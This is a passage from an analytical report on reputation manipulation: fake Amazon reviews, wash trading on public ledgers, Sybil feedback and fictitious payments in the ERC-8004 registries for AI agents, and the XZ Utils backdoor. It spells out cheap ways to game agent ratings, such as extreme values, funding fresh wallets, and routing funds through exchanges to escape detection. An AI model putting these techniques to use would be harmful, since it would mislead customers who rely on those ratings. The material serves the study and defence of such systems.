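The draft says that Amazon would lose a little revenue by eliminating fake reviews, but in its simulations revenue is 1% lower with both fake reviews and mistrust than with neither. The 2025 version concludes that fake reviews ultimately harm the platform.

Even so, Amazon may have little reason to remove fake reviews. If it deleted them all without shoppers noticing, the draft's figures imply that its revenue would fall by another 0.8%, because manipulated products would sell less and shoppers would be as suspicious as before. Revenue would end up about 1% above its starting point only once trust recovered. If Amazon instead left the fake reviews in place and persuaded shoppers that ratings were reliable, revenue would rise by 1.7%. The most profitable short-run policy is therefore to advertise strict enforcement and remove just enough fake reviews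 to be believed. Gandhi and colleagues doubt that this would fool shoppers for long.

Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin reach a similar result with a model in which sellers can change their behavior. Good sellers deliver what buyers paid for, and bad sellers keep the money. The platform labels a share α of good sellers and a share β of bad sellers as good. A bad seller gains 1 from a sale and a good seller gains r, which is less than 1, and both pay a commission c. Sellers gradually copy whichever type earns more. In the stable outcome, the share of good sellers is

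(1 − β) / (r(1 − α) + 1 − β).

Suppose r = 0.85 and the platform recognizes 90% of good sellers. If it never labels a bad seller as good, 92% of sellers are good. If it labels 70% of bad sellers as good, 78% are good. But the share of visits that end in a sale rises from about 91% to 93% because bad sellers find more buyers, so the platform earns more commission even though more buyers lose their money.

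The platform can mislabel only so many bad sellers, because good sellers stay only if α(r − c) > β(1 − c), and if they leave, buyers stop buying. With a commission of 0.1, the platform in the example can mislabel up to 75% of bad sellers. With a commission of 0.72, good sellers earn so little per sale that the limit falls to 42%. A platform that can set a high commission may therefore profit from paying for accurate ratings, while one with a fixed commission may even pay to make them less accurate.

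Buyers in this model know how often the labels are wrong. People in the Amazon survey could not identify manipulated products, though they made reasonable guesses about the overall rate. But real buyers may learn of a change in the rate only after many bad purchases, so a platform could exceed the limit for some time before its sales fell.

### Fake reviews and the law

In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule has banned the sale and purchase of fake consumer reviews since October 2024. The maximum penalty is almost $52,000 per violation, according to UCLA Anderson Review. A fake review that brings five additional sales of the $25 product, which costs $15 to make, earns the seller about $21 after costs. A one-in-2,500 chance of the maximum penalty would cancel that profit.

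Finding the sellers and collecting the money is difficult. He and colleagues found trademark records for the sellers of about 70% of the products they studied, and 84% of those products came from sellers in China.

British law also puts pressure on the platforms. Since April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned fake reviews and required businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against them. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine offenders up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court. In June 2025, Amazon gave the authority a formal undertaking to detect fake reviews better and to punish the sellers and reviewers behind them, with penalties that include bans. A fine on that scale would far exceed the 1 or 2% of revenue at stake in the simulations, so a platform that expected enforcement would have a financial reason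 to remove fake reviews even before shoppers noticed them.

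## Field studies of wash trading on public ledgers

Amazon and Taobao keep their sales records private, but anyone can download the records of a public blockchain. Every trade is a signed, permanent entry that lists two accounts (also called wallets), an amount and a time, which makes these ledgers the closest precedent for a public log of agents' jobs. But one principal may control both wallets. Wash trading is trading with oneself or an accomplice to create the appearance of real activity. An agent that pays its own Sybil identity through x402 is also wash trading.

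### One wash trade and its costs

*A Game of NFTs* (La Morgia, Mei and colleagues, 2022) describes a case on LooksRare, a marketplace for NFTs (unique blockchain tokens that usually represent a digital artwork or collectible). One account sold an NFT to another for several hundred ETH, Ethereum's currency, and LooksRare took a 2% fee. The second account then sold the NFT back for the price minus the fee, which was the amount the first account had received. In less than an hour, the two accounts made eight sales totaling 5,734 ETH, or about $19.3 million.

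Each day, LooksRare divided a set number of its own tokens among its users in proportion to their trading volume. The two accounts claimed tokens worth $1.49 million, or 7.7 cents for each dollar they traded. They had paid about $387,000 in marketplace fees, or 2 cents per dollar traded, and $1,200 in network fees, which left a profit of about $1.1 million.

Wash trading can also inflate an NFT's apparent price. On OpenSea, a larger marketplace without such rewards, three accounts passed an NFT around in a circle while its price rose from 0.66 to 12.5 ETH. Its owner had bought it for 0.99 ETH and sold it to an outsider for 14.85 ETH, a profit of more than $44,000 after fees. But on the three marketplaces without rewards that La Morgia and colleagues examined, about 65% of wash-traded NFTs were never sold to an outside buyer. Of the 4,126 that were, only half brought a profit after fees. On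 LooksRare, by contrast, 80% of the operations that claimed rewards were profitable. Traders there received rewards automatically under a formula, while those relying on a fake price history needed a buyer who believed it.

Exchanges have a third motive, which is to raise their ranking. Cong, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Crypto Wash Trading*, found that CoinMarketCap, a popular comparison site, ranked cryptocurrency exchanges almost exactly by reported volume. In one passage they estimate that an exchange that fakes 70% of its volume rises 46 places, and in another they put the rise at more than 25.

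### Estimates from trade sizes

The exchanges that Cong and colleagues studied match trades on their own computers, not on a blockchain. The public data from such exchanges give prices, amounts and times but, as *Detecting unusual trading patterns on cryptocurrency exchanges by means of complexity measures* (2026) points out, no trader identities. Cong and colleagues therefore looked for statistical traces of fake trades. They had 448 million trades from 29 exchanges between July and November 2019, and used three exchanges licensed by New York State as an honest benchmark. They ran three tests:

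- **First digits.** In many natural data sets, a number starts with the digit N with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/N), which is 30.1% for 1 and 4.6% for 9. This is Benford's law.
- **Round sizes.** People prefer round amounts, and trading software often does not. On one licensed exchange, trades of exactly 0.02 bitcoin made up 16.4% of all trades between 0.015 and 0.025, while no unrounded amount exceeded 2.5%.
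- **Large trades.** In ordinary markets, the share of trades larger than x falls roughly in proportion to x^(−α), with α between 1 and 2.

The licensed exchanges passed every test. The better-known unlicensed exchanges failed 21% of the tests on average, and the more obscure ones failed 62%.

To estimate fake volume, Cong and colleagues measured how much unrounded trading accompanies round trading on licensed exchanges, and counted any excess on unlicensed exchanges as fake. Suppose licensed exchanges have $2 of unrounded trades for every $1 of round ones. An unlicensed exchange with $10 million in round trades and $90 million in unrounded ones would then have about $70 million in fake volume. By this method, wash trading averaged 77.5% of volume on the unlicensed exchanges.

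That figure is too high if honest automated trading was more common on those exchanges, and too low if some of the fakers' software used round amounts. Adjusting for the exchanges' age, rank and web traffic reduced it to about 61%. A second estimate, which counts only departures from Benford's law, gave 16.3%. Cong and colleagues treat this as a lower bound because the method misses fake trades whose first digits follow that law.

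Digit tests have also missed wash trading on blockchains. *NFT Bubbles* (2023) found that NFT prices followed Benford's law closely even though the data contained wash trades. Someone faking trades can choose the amounts, so passing such a test is weak evidence of honesty.

### Loops of accounts

A public ledger lets researchers detect wash trading more directly. Victor and Weintraud (2021), in *Detecting and Quantifying Wash Trading on Decentralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges*, examined almost 9 million trades on IDEX and EtherDelta, two early exchanges that settled trades on Ethereum. They first identified groups of accounts among which tokens had traveled in closed loops at least 100 times. They then searched for sets of trades within an hour, a day or a week that left every account with almost exactly what it had at the start. For example, if account 1 sells 100 tokens to account 2, which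 sells them to account 3, which sells them back to account 1, no account's position has changed but the volume has grown by 300.

A study of the exchanges IDEX and EtherDelta found $159 million in wash trades between 2017 and May 2020, which made up 4.0% of all trades on IDEX and 1.3% on EtherDelta. Wash trades exceeded half of IDEX's volume in several weeks of late 2017, and reached up to 20% of volume on both exchanges from 2018 before declining. About a tenth of the tokens on EtherDelta had almost no trades except wash trades.

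Victor and Weintraud call their total a lower bound. Their method can miss a ring that repeats its loop fewer than 100 times, or one whose loop is broken when an outsider happens to buy the tokens midway. It can also wrongly flag two short-term speculators who keep trading with each other by chance. But most of the cases on EtherDelta were accounts trading with themselves, which is clearly wash trading.

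La Morgia and colleagues also began with loops, but they required further evidence of a connection. The accounts had to break even apart from network fees, receive money from a common source, or send their money to a common destination afterwards. They also counted trades that an account made with itself. They found $3.4 billion in wash trades up to January 18, 2022, of which 97% took place on LooksRare. Wash trading made up 84.8% of volume on LooksRare and 0.5% on OpenSea.

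LooksRare opened on January 10, according to *The Dark Side of NFTs* (2023), so the 84.8% covers little more than its first week. *Unveiling Wash Trading in Popular NFT Markets* (2024), which extends into 2023, reports a higher share, 94.5% of volume. Those wash trades made up only 22.1% of transactions because they were far larger than ordinary sales. Weighting entries by value helps against penny sales, but it would have made this marketplace's record more misleading.

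The estimate by La Morgia and colleagues would be too low if wash traders kept passing NFTs to new accounts without closing a loop. It could be too high because an earlier payment between two accounts in a loop was enough to confirm wash trading. For example, two friends who traded NFTs with each other would be counted as wash traders if one had once paid the other back for a meal.

### Rings on Polymarket

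Polymarket is a prediction market, where people trade shares that pay $1 if a given event happens and nothing otherwise. In November 2024, two wallets named MAY175 and MAY176 passed 7,291 shares back and forth 90 times in half an hour, until an outsider's order came between theirs. The two wallets belonged to a group of 200 that traded $113 million, almost entirely among themselves, and lost a total of $57.86.

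The example comes from a Columbia University study by Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, whose first version appeared in November 2025. Their method does not need closed loops. Each wallet starts with a score between 0 and 1, which is the share of its volume in markets where it has closed out a position at least once. Many honest traders do this too, so the method then considers their trading partners. It repeatedly updates each score to

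½ × (the wallet's initial score + the average score of its partners),

weighting the partners by volume, until the scores settle.

In a ring whose members always close their positions and trade only with each other, every score stays at 1. An honest dealer that constantly buys and sells may also start at 1. But if its customers hold their shares to the end and trade only with the dealer, they start at 0, and the dealer's score settles at 2/3 and theirs at 1/3. The method flags a trade when both wallets score above a threshold. The threshold is set separately for each market, between 0.8 and 0.99, at the point where trading between suspected and unsuspected wallets is lowest.

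Sirolly and colleagues flagged 24.2% of all shares traded between November 2022 and October 2025. Using a single threshold for all markets gave 18.0% at 0.99 and 29.2% at 0.9. The weekly percentage flagged peaked at almost 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and returned to about 20% in early October.

These are percentages of the number of contracts traded, not of their dollar value. Traders can inflate that number cheaply with contracts that cost a tenth of a cent each. In one market on a Romanian presidential candidate, traders exchanged 326.5 million contracts worth $2.6 million in total, and the method flagged 98.5% of that volume.

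The method misses some rings. It flagged none of the trades within a group of 1,816 wallets whose central wallet always kept some shares in reserve while trading. It also flagged nothing in the three largest markets, all on the 2024 US presidential election, although the research firm Chaos Labs had attributed about a third of volume in the presidential market to wash trading.

The estimate would be too high if honest automated traders mostly traded with each other and closed their positions. Nobody has a list of confirmed cases to check this against. But with a fixed threshold of 0.8 or higher, the method flags almost no wash trading before June 2024. If it often mistook honest trading for wash trading, it should have flagged trades in that period too.

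Different detectors give very different results on the same ledger. When Sirolly and colleagues applied a version of Victor and Weintraud's loop method to Polymarket, it caught only 26.5% of the volume that their own method had flagged. Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, used a direct test for self-dealing on 600 Polymarket markets in early 2026 and found a median wash share of 1% and a maximum of 22%. He calls this a lower bound. His low median is consistent with Sirolly and colleagues' 24.2%, because they flagged trades in fewer than a tenth of all markets, which makes the median in their data zero.

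### Wallets with separate funding

Payment histories are the main advantage of a public ledger over an ordinary sales record. La Morgia and colleagues found that the accounts shared both a source and a destination of money in 57% of the wash trading operations they confirmed. Sirolly and colleagues traced a network of 1,028 wallets back to a single wallet, which had sent about $5,000 to each of six others. Their scoring method, which does not use transfers, flagged 99.9% of the trading within this network. This is good evidence that the method can detect a ring, at least one with such a visible trail.

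The tracing stopped at that first wallet, which had received its money from the exchanges Bybit and OKX. An exchange pools its customers' money, so the ledger shows a withdrawal as a payment from the exchange and does not identify the customer. La Morgia and colleagues found 737 operations in which exchanges had funded the accounts, but this was not evidence of a connection because an exchange pays thousands of unrelated people. They detected 2,777 operations only because the accounts later sent their money to the same place. A principal who funds each wallet through an exchange and withdraws the money the same way avoids both tests.

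The pattern of trades is then the only evidence left, and it cannot show whether two wallets belong to one principal, to two accomplices or, occasionally, to strangers running similar software. Researchers have become more careful about this. *Early-Buyer Groups and Fast-Wallet Teams on a Bonding-Curve Launchpad* (2026) treats matching behavior among wallets as grounds for a hypothesis of coordination, not as proof of common ownership. *ManiScope* (2026), a tool for analyzing manipulation, lets users adjust how it groups addresses because no single grouping suits every purpose. A log of agents' jobs without payment records would provide even fewer clues.

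### Fees, rewards and the law

Faking a million dollars in trading volume cost the MAY wallets about 50 cents on Polymarket, which charged no fees. The same volume cost $3,000 in trading fees on IDEX and EtherDelta, and $20,000 on LooksRare. Of these markets, LooksRare still had by far the largest share of wash trading, because its rewards more than covered the fees.

The reward for each dollar traded was the value of the day's tokens divided by the day's total volume. Ignoring network costs, wash trading was profitable as long as this reward exceeded the fee. If the day's tokens are worth $1 million and the fee is 2%, wash traders can profitably push volume up to $50 million. With a fee of 15%, the limit is about $6.7 million. Halving the value of the day's tokens would halve both limits.

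The evidence mostly fits this calculation. NFT wash trading peaked on January 11, 2022, the day after LooksRare opened. *Unveiling Wash Trading in Popular NFT Markets* reports that wash volume on LooksRare rose and fell with changes in the reward rules, and dropped significantly when LooksRare reduced the rewards. But *Non-fungible token transactions* (2022) found that many users kept wash trading after LooksRare had raised its fees and limited daily rewards, presumably because the rewards still exceeded the costs.

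La Morgia and colleagues found no wash trading on Foundation, a marketplace that charged a 15% fee, and suspect that the fee was the reason. Comparisons between marketplaces are weaker evidence than changes within a single marketplace, because marketplaces differ in other ways. Rarible, for instance, charged 2%, and almost all the wash traders who claimed its rewards made a profit, but wash trading was only 2.6% of its volume.

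Cong and colleagues found no systematic relationship between fees and wash trading on the exchanges they studied. They suspect that the exchanges themselves do much of the wash trading, which may help explain the result, since an exchange that trades with itself pays the fee to itself.

Polymarket users were hoping for a reward before the company had confirmed one. They expected it to issue a token and distribute it according to past activity, and in October 2025 it confirmed that it would. Polymarket charged no fees in the spring of 2025, so fees cannot explain the decline in wash trading then. Sirolly and colleagues suggest that Polymarket may have acted against wash traders, or that the traders may have learned to avoid patterns like those the method detects. Identity checks may also deter wash trading. Wash trading on IDEX was lower after the exchange introduced them in July 2019, but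 traders were also moving to newer exchanges at the time.

Rewards also attract honest trading, so a sudden increase in volume is harder to interpret. In September 2026, Kalshi (2026), a competitor of Polymarket, denied rumors of wash trading on its new futures platform and pointed to the incentives it pays for liquidity.

The United States has banned wash trading in commodity markets since the Commodity Exchange Act of 1936. In a July 2020 settlement with the Ontario Securities Commission, the Canadian exchange Coinsquare admitted to about 840,000 wash trades, worth some 590,000 bitcoins.

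## Measurements of reputation registries for AI agents

The ERC-8004 registries have been live on Ethereum since January 2026, so researchers can now study ratings of AI agents much as they studied trades on public ledgers. One registry lists agents, and another stores feedback about them.

### How a wallet rates an agent

To rate an agent, a wallet calls a function in the feedback registry. Quicknode (2026), a company that runs blockchain infrastructure, lists the function's inputs: the agent's number, a value, its number of decimal places, two tags, the address of a service, and the location and hash of a file with details. For example, a value of 85 with no decimal places and the tag "quality" means 85 out of 100 for quality. The registry records the wallet that sent the transaction as the reviewer, so nobody can submit a rating in another wallet's name.

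The registry's one safeguard against self-praise is a rule that an agent's registered owner and operators may not rate it. Because the rule only compares wallet addresses, an owner can get around it by sending a little money to a new wallet and rating the agent from there.

The first draft of *ERC-8004*, from August 2025, made fake feedback harder to submit. Clients had to register as well as agents, and an agent had to authorize a client before the client could give feedback. The reference software also charged 0.005 ETH per registration. At $3,000 per ETH, registering ten fake reviewers would have cost $150. A participant in the discussion thread objected that a fixed fee could be trivial or large depending on the market, and that people who did not want to pay would set up their own registries. A developer replied that the next version would have no fee.

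A later draft on Ethereum's site no longer required clients to register, which made it easier for applications to collect feedback. It still required agents to authorize their reviewers and limited scores to 0–100. The deployed function has neither restriction, so an agent can no longer choose its reviewers, and wallets that never dealt with it can rate it.

### Ratings without a common scale

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, by Xiong, Li and colleagues, measures the results of this design. It covers Ethereum and two blockchains with lower fees, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from the registries' launch to May 13, 2026. By then the three had 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 feedback records. Xiong and colleagues argue that an agent's average rating is a useful sign of trustworthiness only under four conditions:

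- The ratings in the average measure the same thing on the same scale.
- A few hostile ratings cannot move the average arbitrarily.
- Each rating reflects a real interaction that others can verify.
- Manipulating the average costs more than it can bring in.

They conclude that the registry, as deployed, meets none of them.

The first condition fails because developers choose their own tags and scales. On Base, 730 of the 764 values above 100 are revenue figures in dollars. If an agent has one quality rating of 80 and one revenue record of 1,600, its average "score" is 840. Restricting the average to a single tag does not always help. For example, the 19 Ethereum records tagged "review" mix a five-point scale with a hundred-point one. Xiong and colleagues found no significant correlation between agents' scores on one blockchain and their scores on another.

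### Ratings without evidence

On Ethereum, 98.7% of feedback records cite neither a payment nor a task. The share is 99.3% on Base and 100% on BNB Smart Chain.

Some reviewers may have omitted evidence of a real job, so Xiong and colleagues also looked up the payment histories of all reviewers on Base. Only 6.2% had ever sent the kind of payment that x402 uses, and these reviewers wrote 5.1% of the records. The others could have paid from a different wallet, paid by other means or used a free service, so the test does not show that their ratings are false.

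Of the 28,592 rated agents on Base, 11,800 had given no address for a registration file, and only 4,495 had a valid file that declared a service. It is therefore unclear what job most of the reviewers could have been rating. But not every review implies that the reviewer hired the agent. Many tags on Base concern risks, such as "contractrisk" and "counterparty", which software could assess without hiring the agent. Such a review is an unsolicited opinion and is misleading only if a customer mistakes it for a client's report.

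The few payment proofs are also hard to interpret. On Base, 669 records cite an x402 payment by its unique number, so anyone can confirm that the payment happened. For 668 of these records, the money went to an escrow contract that all the jobs on one platform share, so the payment does not show which agent the escrow later paid.

### The price of a better score

Suppose an agent has n ratings with an average of m, and someone wants to bring the average to τ with one more rating. The required value is

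v = (n + 1)τ − nm.

An agent with ten ratings that average 80 needs an eleventh rating of 11 × 90 − 10 × 80 = 190 to raise its average to a threshold of 90. The registry accepts that rating because it allows any value between −10³⁸ and 10³⁸.

If it limited ratings to 100, the manipulator would need several. The number of ratings of 100 that bring the average to τ is

k = n(τ − m) / (100 − τ),

rounded up if necessary. In the example, this is 10 × 10 / 10 = 10.

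Xiong and colleagues put the median network fee for one rating at $0.0027 on Base, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.055 on Ethereum. On Base, one rating with a value of 190 therefore costs $0.0027, and ten ratings with a value of 100 cost $0.027. The cost rises as the threshold approaches the maximum, but the 190 ratings of 100 needed to reach an average of 99 would still cost only about $0.51 on Base.

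Most manipulators would need fewer. Rated agents have an average of 2.0 ratings on Ethereum, 4.3 on Base and 6.8 on BNB Smart Chain. A single rating of 100 is enough to bring the median agent to the threshold of 90.

The same method can ruin a competitor's reputation. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero. If the scale were limited, pushing the average below 90 would take 171 ratings of zero and cost about 46 cents at the Base fee. That is far more than the fee for a single rating, but it would deter almost no one.

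### Is a score worth manipulating?

To estimate what a manipulator could gain, Xiong and colleagues added up the x402 payments to each agent's wallet on Base. Among agents with at least one payment that clearly belonged to them, the median total was $0.70, or 259 times the fee for one rating, and the mean was $16.74.

That ratio overstates the incentive, because $0.70 is the agent's revenue, not the extra profit from a better score. If a better score raised revenue by 10% and the agent kept a fifth of the increase as profit, the median agent would gain 1.4 cents. That would pay for one fake rating on Base, but not the ten that a limited scale would require in the example. An agent with the mean revenue would gain about 33 cents, enough to pay for all ten. The true gain may be larger, because the revenue figures omit payments through escrow and to wallets that several agents share.

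How much customers rely on these scores is unknown. Xiong and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether manipulated ratings have caused anyone to lose money.

### Reviewers with a common first funder

A new wallet needs the blockchain's own currency to pay network fees, and another account has to send it the first amount. Xiong and colleagues traced reviewers' wallets to these first funders. If account P sends the first money to reviewers R1 and R2, and R2 sends the first money to reviewer R3, all three reviewers belong to one group under P. A group can span several blockchains. Xiong and colleagues ignore funders that are smart contracts (programs on the blockchain) because they treat these as shared infrastructure.

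They flagged every reviewer who shared a first funder with another and then recalculated the ratings without the flagged reviewers' feedback.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Flagged share of reviewers | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Flagged share of feedback | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

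On BNB Smart Chain and Base, removing the flagged feedback leaves most rated agents with no rating, so their old scores cannot be replaced with corrected ones.

Some groups of reviewers behaved in ways that suggest coordination. On BNB Smart Chain, one account had funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 records, or 74% of all feedback on that chain. In their busiest 24 hours, they submitted 6,295 records, about one every 14 seconds. On Ethereum, nine reviewers who shared a funder wrote 90 records about three agents, and 89% of these records scored the agent 100.

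The clearest case is on Base, where 80 wallets each gave ten agents a score of 100. Only one of the wallets ever sent another transaction. At the median fee, the 800 ratings cost about $2.16. A smart contract had funded these wallets, so the basic method would have ignored the link. Xiong and colleagues found it by tracing the contract's payments back to the account that had ordered them.

### Strangers who use the same exchange

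Two strangers who fund new wallets from the same exchange can have the same first funder. La Morgia and colleagues disregarded shared exchanges for this reason, but Xiong and colleagues describe no such exception in their method or in the appendix on the behavior of the flagged groups. A company that provides wallets for its customers' agents and funds them from one account would also give unrelated wallets the same first funder.

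Being flagged therefore doesn't prove that an identity is a Sybil, and the true share of Sybils could be higher than the flagged share because a ring can fund its wallets from several exchanges or through smart contracts.

This matters little on BNB Smart Chain, because a single group wrote three-quarters of the feedback and behaved like a script. It matters more on Base, where the funding link is weaker evidence by itself, but the many ratings for agents that declared no service also suggest automated feedback.

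The Ethereum figures are the least certain. Flagged reviewers on Ethereum wrote only about three records each, compared with about 11 for the others. They wrote 61% of the feedback on agents that had a valid registration and offered a service, but only 41% of all feedback. They also wrote all 40 records that cited a payment or task. Xiong and colleagues conclude that manipulators target the agents most likely to win customers, and that they can invent this evidence because the registry does not check it. But real customers who had funded their wallets from an exchange would leave a similar pattern, because they too would mostly rate agents that offer a service and would be the ones with payments to cite. Separating exchanges from other funders would help distinguish the two explanations.

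### Coordinated feedback that lowers scores

If the flagged reviewers were all farming reputation, their feedback should raise scores. Xiong and colleagues could test this only for agents that had both flagged and unflagged feedback. On Ethereum, flagged feedback raised the scores of 164 such agents by a median of 11 points. On BNB Smart Chain, it lowered the scores of 154 agents by a median of 9.1 points. On Base, it lowered the scores of 2,677 agents by a median of 0.2 points and a mean of 5.2.

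Some of this may be sabotage of competitors. In the group of 20 reviewers on BNB Smart Chain, 73% of the records had a score of 70, which would lower the average of any agent that other reviewers had rated higher. One simpler explanation is that the group's members wanted activity on record for some other reason, as Polymarket's wash traders did when they hoped for a token.

On Base, the lack of a common scale may also contribute. In 957 records tagged "miner-vouch", every value is 1, which apparently means yes, but adding a 1 lowers an average of 80. The direction of the change in the average is therefore a poor guide to a reviewer's intent, and even coordinated feedback is not necessarily an attempt to promote the agent.

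### Work that leaves no entry

*Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a 2026 post by OB-David on the forum ethresear.ch, covers only Ethereum, up to June 9. Of about 34,000 registered agents, 95% had no clients in the registry's records, and only 35 had more than four. About 61% of the agents were registered in batches, and nearly all of these were inactive, but so were 94% of the rest.

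Batch registration can have innocent reasons. Xiong and colleagues found that an account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 agent identities on Base and passed 6,909 of them on to separate addresses.

OB-David found that more active agents tended to have better reputations, but cautions that more activity may simply give others more occasions to leave feedback. Agents rarely rated other agents, and most feedback came from ordinary wallets. OB-David takes this as a sign that people, not agents, still drive the system. But software can also operate an ordinary wallet, so the account type does not show whether a person wrote the feedback.

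One forum participant asked whether agents rarely deal with each other or the registry misses their dealings, since much of their coordination may happen off the blockchain. OB-David agreed that this is a serious limitation on Ethereum, where high fees discourage people from recording feedback, and questioned whether Ethereum is the best place to study the subject. Another participant suggested that agents could prove the integrity of their dealings without publishing them, and that a small group with a verifiable process would produce a more reliable signal than a large open registry.

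Unrecorded work could explain why honest ratings are scarce, but it does not explain why one group submitted 6,295 ratings in a day. The scarcity also makes manipulation easier. If an agent has done a thousand good jobs but only three clients recorded a rating, only those three ratings can dilute a false one.

### Payments that return to the payer

A registry could require proof of payment with every rating, but whether that would help depends on how many payments are genuine. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million in total, from September 17, 2025 to June 23, 2026.

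Fake payments are cheap because an intermediary, the facilitator, submits each payment to the blockchain and pays the network fee. Ling and colleagues estimate the fees for all 136.7 million payments at about $356,000, or a quarter of a cent each, well below the average fee in the Anduin data. A second estimate, from a larger sample of receipts, was $143,000. Public rankings of x402 services by number of payments give operators a reason to inflate the count.

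Several signs of wash trading are less useful here, because honest agents also pay small, identical amounts at all hours, and companies that manage agents' wallets often fund them from one account. Ling and colleagues therefore checked whether money ever left a group of linked wallets. They linked wallets that shared a dedicated funder or an unusual address ending. They did not link wallets through exchange wallets, which avoids the weakness in the study of reviewers.

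They then sorted the payments into three categories. A payment is fictitious if a wallet pays itself, or if the payer and payee belong to the same group and no money leaves that group. It is internal if the payer and payee belong to the same group but some of the group's money goes elsewhere. All other payments are unattributed.

| Category | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | 21.2% | 54.1% |
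| Internal | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Unattributed | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Three wallets account for most of the fictitious payments. In November 2025 they paid themselves about 27 million times, and all three stopped within two seconds of each other. The largest internal group had 337 wallets, which sent 31.6 million payments totaling $415,765 to a central wallet. That wallet returned $408,848, or 98%, to the account that had funded the group.

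The fictitious share is the most reliable figure because it depends least on guesses about who owns a wallet. It implies that at least a fifth of the payments and half of the value were self-dealing. Adding the internal payments raises the share of payments to 85%, but some internal payments could be real purchases by customers whose wallets a single company manages. The share falls to 72% if Ling and colleagues leave out groups supported by only one piece of evidence.

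The timing of payments provides some further support. Wallets in the fictitious and internal categories paid at nearly the same rate day and night, while wallets that paid advertised services outside these categories mostly had a daily rhythm. This evidence is not decisive, because an honest agent that works around the clock would also pay at a steady rate.

Unattributed payments may not be genuine either. Ling and colleagues could trace only $187,861 of their value to services in the catalog they used. They place the value of genuine trade between that figure and $20.3 million, the total not proven fictitious. The revenue that Xiong and colleagues used to estimate the value of a good score may also include fictitious payments, so some of the apparent incentive to manipulate scores could result from earlier manipulation.

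Ling and colleagues also report that daily payments dropped by about 684,000 when the largest facilitator began charging for each payment on January 1, 2026. This was the start of the largest sustained fall in the period. But the operators of some large groups were shutting them down within days of the new fee, and the study does not separate the effect of the fee from that of the shutdowns.

### Who should filter the ratings?

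*ERC-8004* assumed from the start that most scoring would happen outside the registry. The later draft on Ethereum's site says the standard's contribution is to make the signals public in a common format, and that others are expected to build systems that decide which reviewers to trust. The deployed registry's averaging function therefore requires a list of reviewers to include.

Participants in the *ERC-8004* thread debated stakes in similar terms. One wanted agents to lock up money as a sign of trust in each other. Another answered that building this into the standard would make it too restrictive, and that developers could add stakes on top, using a mechanism that suits their use.

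This approach lets filters improve without a change to the registry, but it depends on someone building them. Quicknode's explorer applies a simple filter to its score, counting only values from 0 to 100 with tags on an approved list. This would exclude the rating of 190 and the revenue figures but still count ten fake ratings of 100 if their tag was on the list.

Xiong and colleagues recommend that the standard include a common test of whether an agent is live, so that search tools can hide placeholders, and a list that defines the unit and range of each tag. They would also replace the plain average with a median or an average that leaves out extreme values, and limit how much each reviewer can contribute. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.

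These changes would make scores easier to compare and would stop a single extreme rating from distorting a score. They would do less against a group of wallets. If an agent has ten honest ratings of 80, ten fake ratings of 100 from ten wallets raise both the median and the average to 90.

Each rating should also refer to a settled payment or a verified task, or the registry should at least count ratings with and without such evidence separately. Ratings with more influence should cost more, either through a stake that the reviewer can lose or by giving more weight to larger payments. Weighting ratings by payment volume would be dangerous, however, since more than half the value in the x402 data was fictitious. It would be useful only if the registry could exclude payments that return to the payer.

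The last recommendation is to limit the influence of each principal instead of each wallet. The registry would group reviewers by shared funding or verified identity, cap each group's weight, and bar the owner's whole group from rating the owner's agent. If each group had one vote, the ten fake ratings would raise the average from 80 to only 81.8. *AgentValve* (2026), a proposed system for authorizing agents' payments, cites the same measurements but relies on trust links of limited capacity. As with maximum flow, new identities cannot increase the trust that honest agents extend to the group.

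Xiong and colleagues have not tested their proposals. Exchanges would make it difficult to group wallets by funder. Treating an exchange as an ordinary funder would leave thousands of unrelated customers sharing one vote, but exempting exchanges would let a ring fund each wallet with a separate withdrawal to avoid being grouped. The three wallets that paid themselves 27 million times had received their first money from the exchanges Binance and Gate.

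## Case reports and experiments with AI agents

The registry data cover thousands of accounts but seldom show what the account owners wanted. Open-source software offers fuller cases, because the work, the discussions and sometimes the betrayal are public. Most projects keep their code in Git, a program that stores each accepted change, or commit, with a hash of the commit before it. Contributors can also sign their commits. This history is close to an authenticated log, and programmers judge contributors by it, so someone whose changes many projects have accepted looks competent and trustworthy.

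### Two years of real work on XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of free data-compression tools included in most versions of Linux. For years, a single volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it in his spare time. An account named Jia Tan appeared on the code-hosting site GitHub in 2021, sent the project a first small change that October, and later sent more useful ones.

In spring 2022, other people began to complain on the project's mailing list. Someone called Jigar Kumar wrote that Collin was too slow to accept changes and that the project needed a new maintainer. Someone called Dennis Ens asked whether Collin still looked after a related project. Collin answered that he had long-term mental health problems, and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Neither complainer has left any other clear trace online, so investigators suspect that both were sock puppets of whoever controlled Jia Tan, though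 nobody has proved it.

By early 2023, Jia Tan could add changes directly to XZ Utils and was publishing the project's releases. In February 2024, the account added test files that concealed a backdoor. On certain Linux systems, the next two releases let the holder of a secret key run commands through SSH, the standard program for remote logins. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published his findings on March 29, 2024. By then the backdoor had reached mostly test editions of Linux. The people behind Jia Tan remain unknown.

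Checking the code history would not have exposed them, because Jia Tan really had written hundreds of changes, many useful, and signed the releases with a valid key. Collin was not an accomplice, so these interactions were genuine in every sense used so far. Even the concealed backdoor was recorded as an ordinary commit by an authorized maintainer.

A careful reader could have found the script that activated the backdoor by comparing the packaged releases with the public code, which did not contain it. But packages often contain generated files that the public code lacks, so a difference alone was not alarming. The comparison would also have revealed nothing before the script appeared in February 2024.

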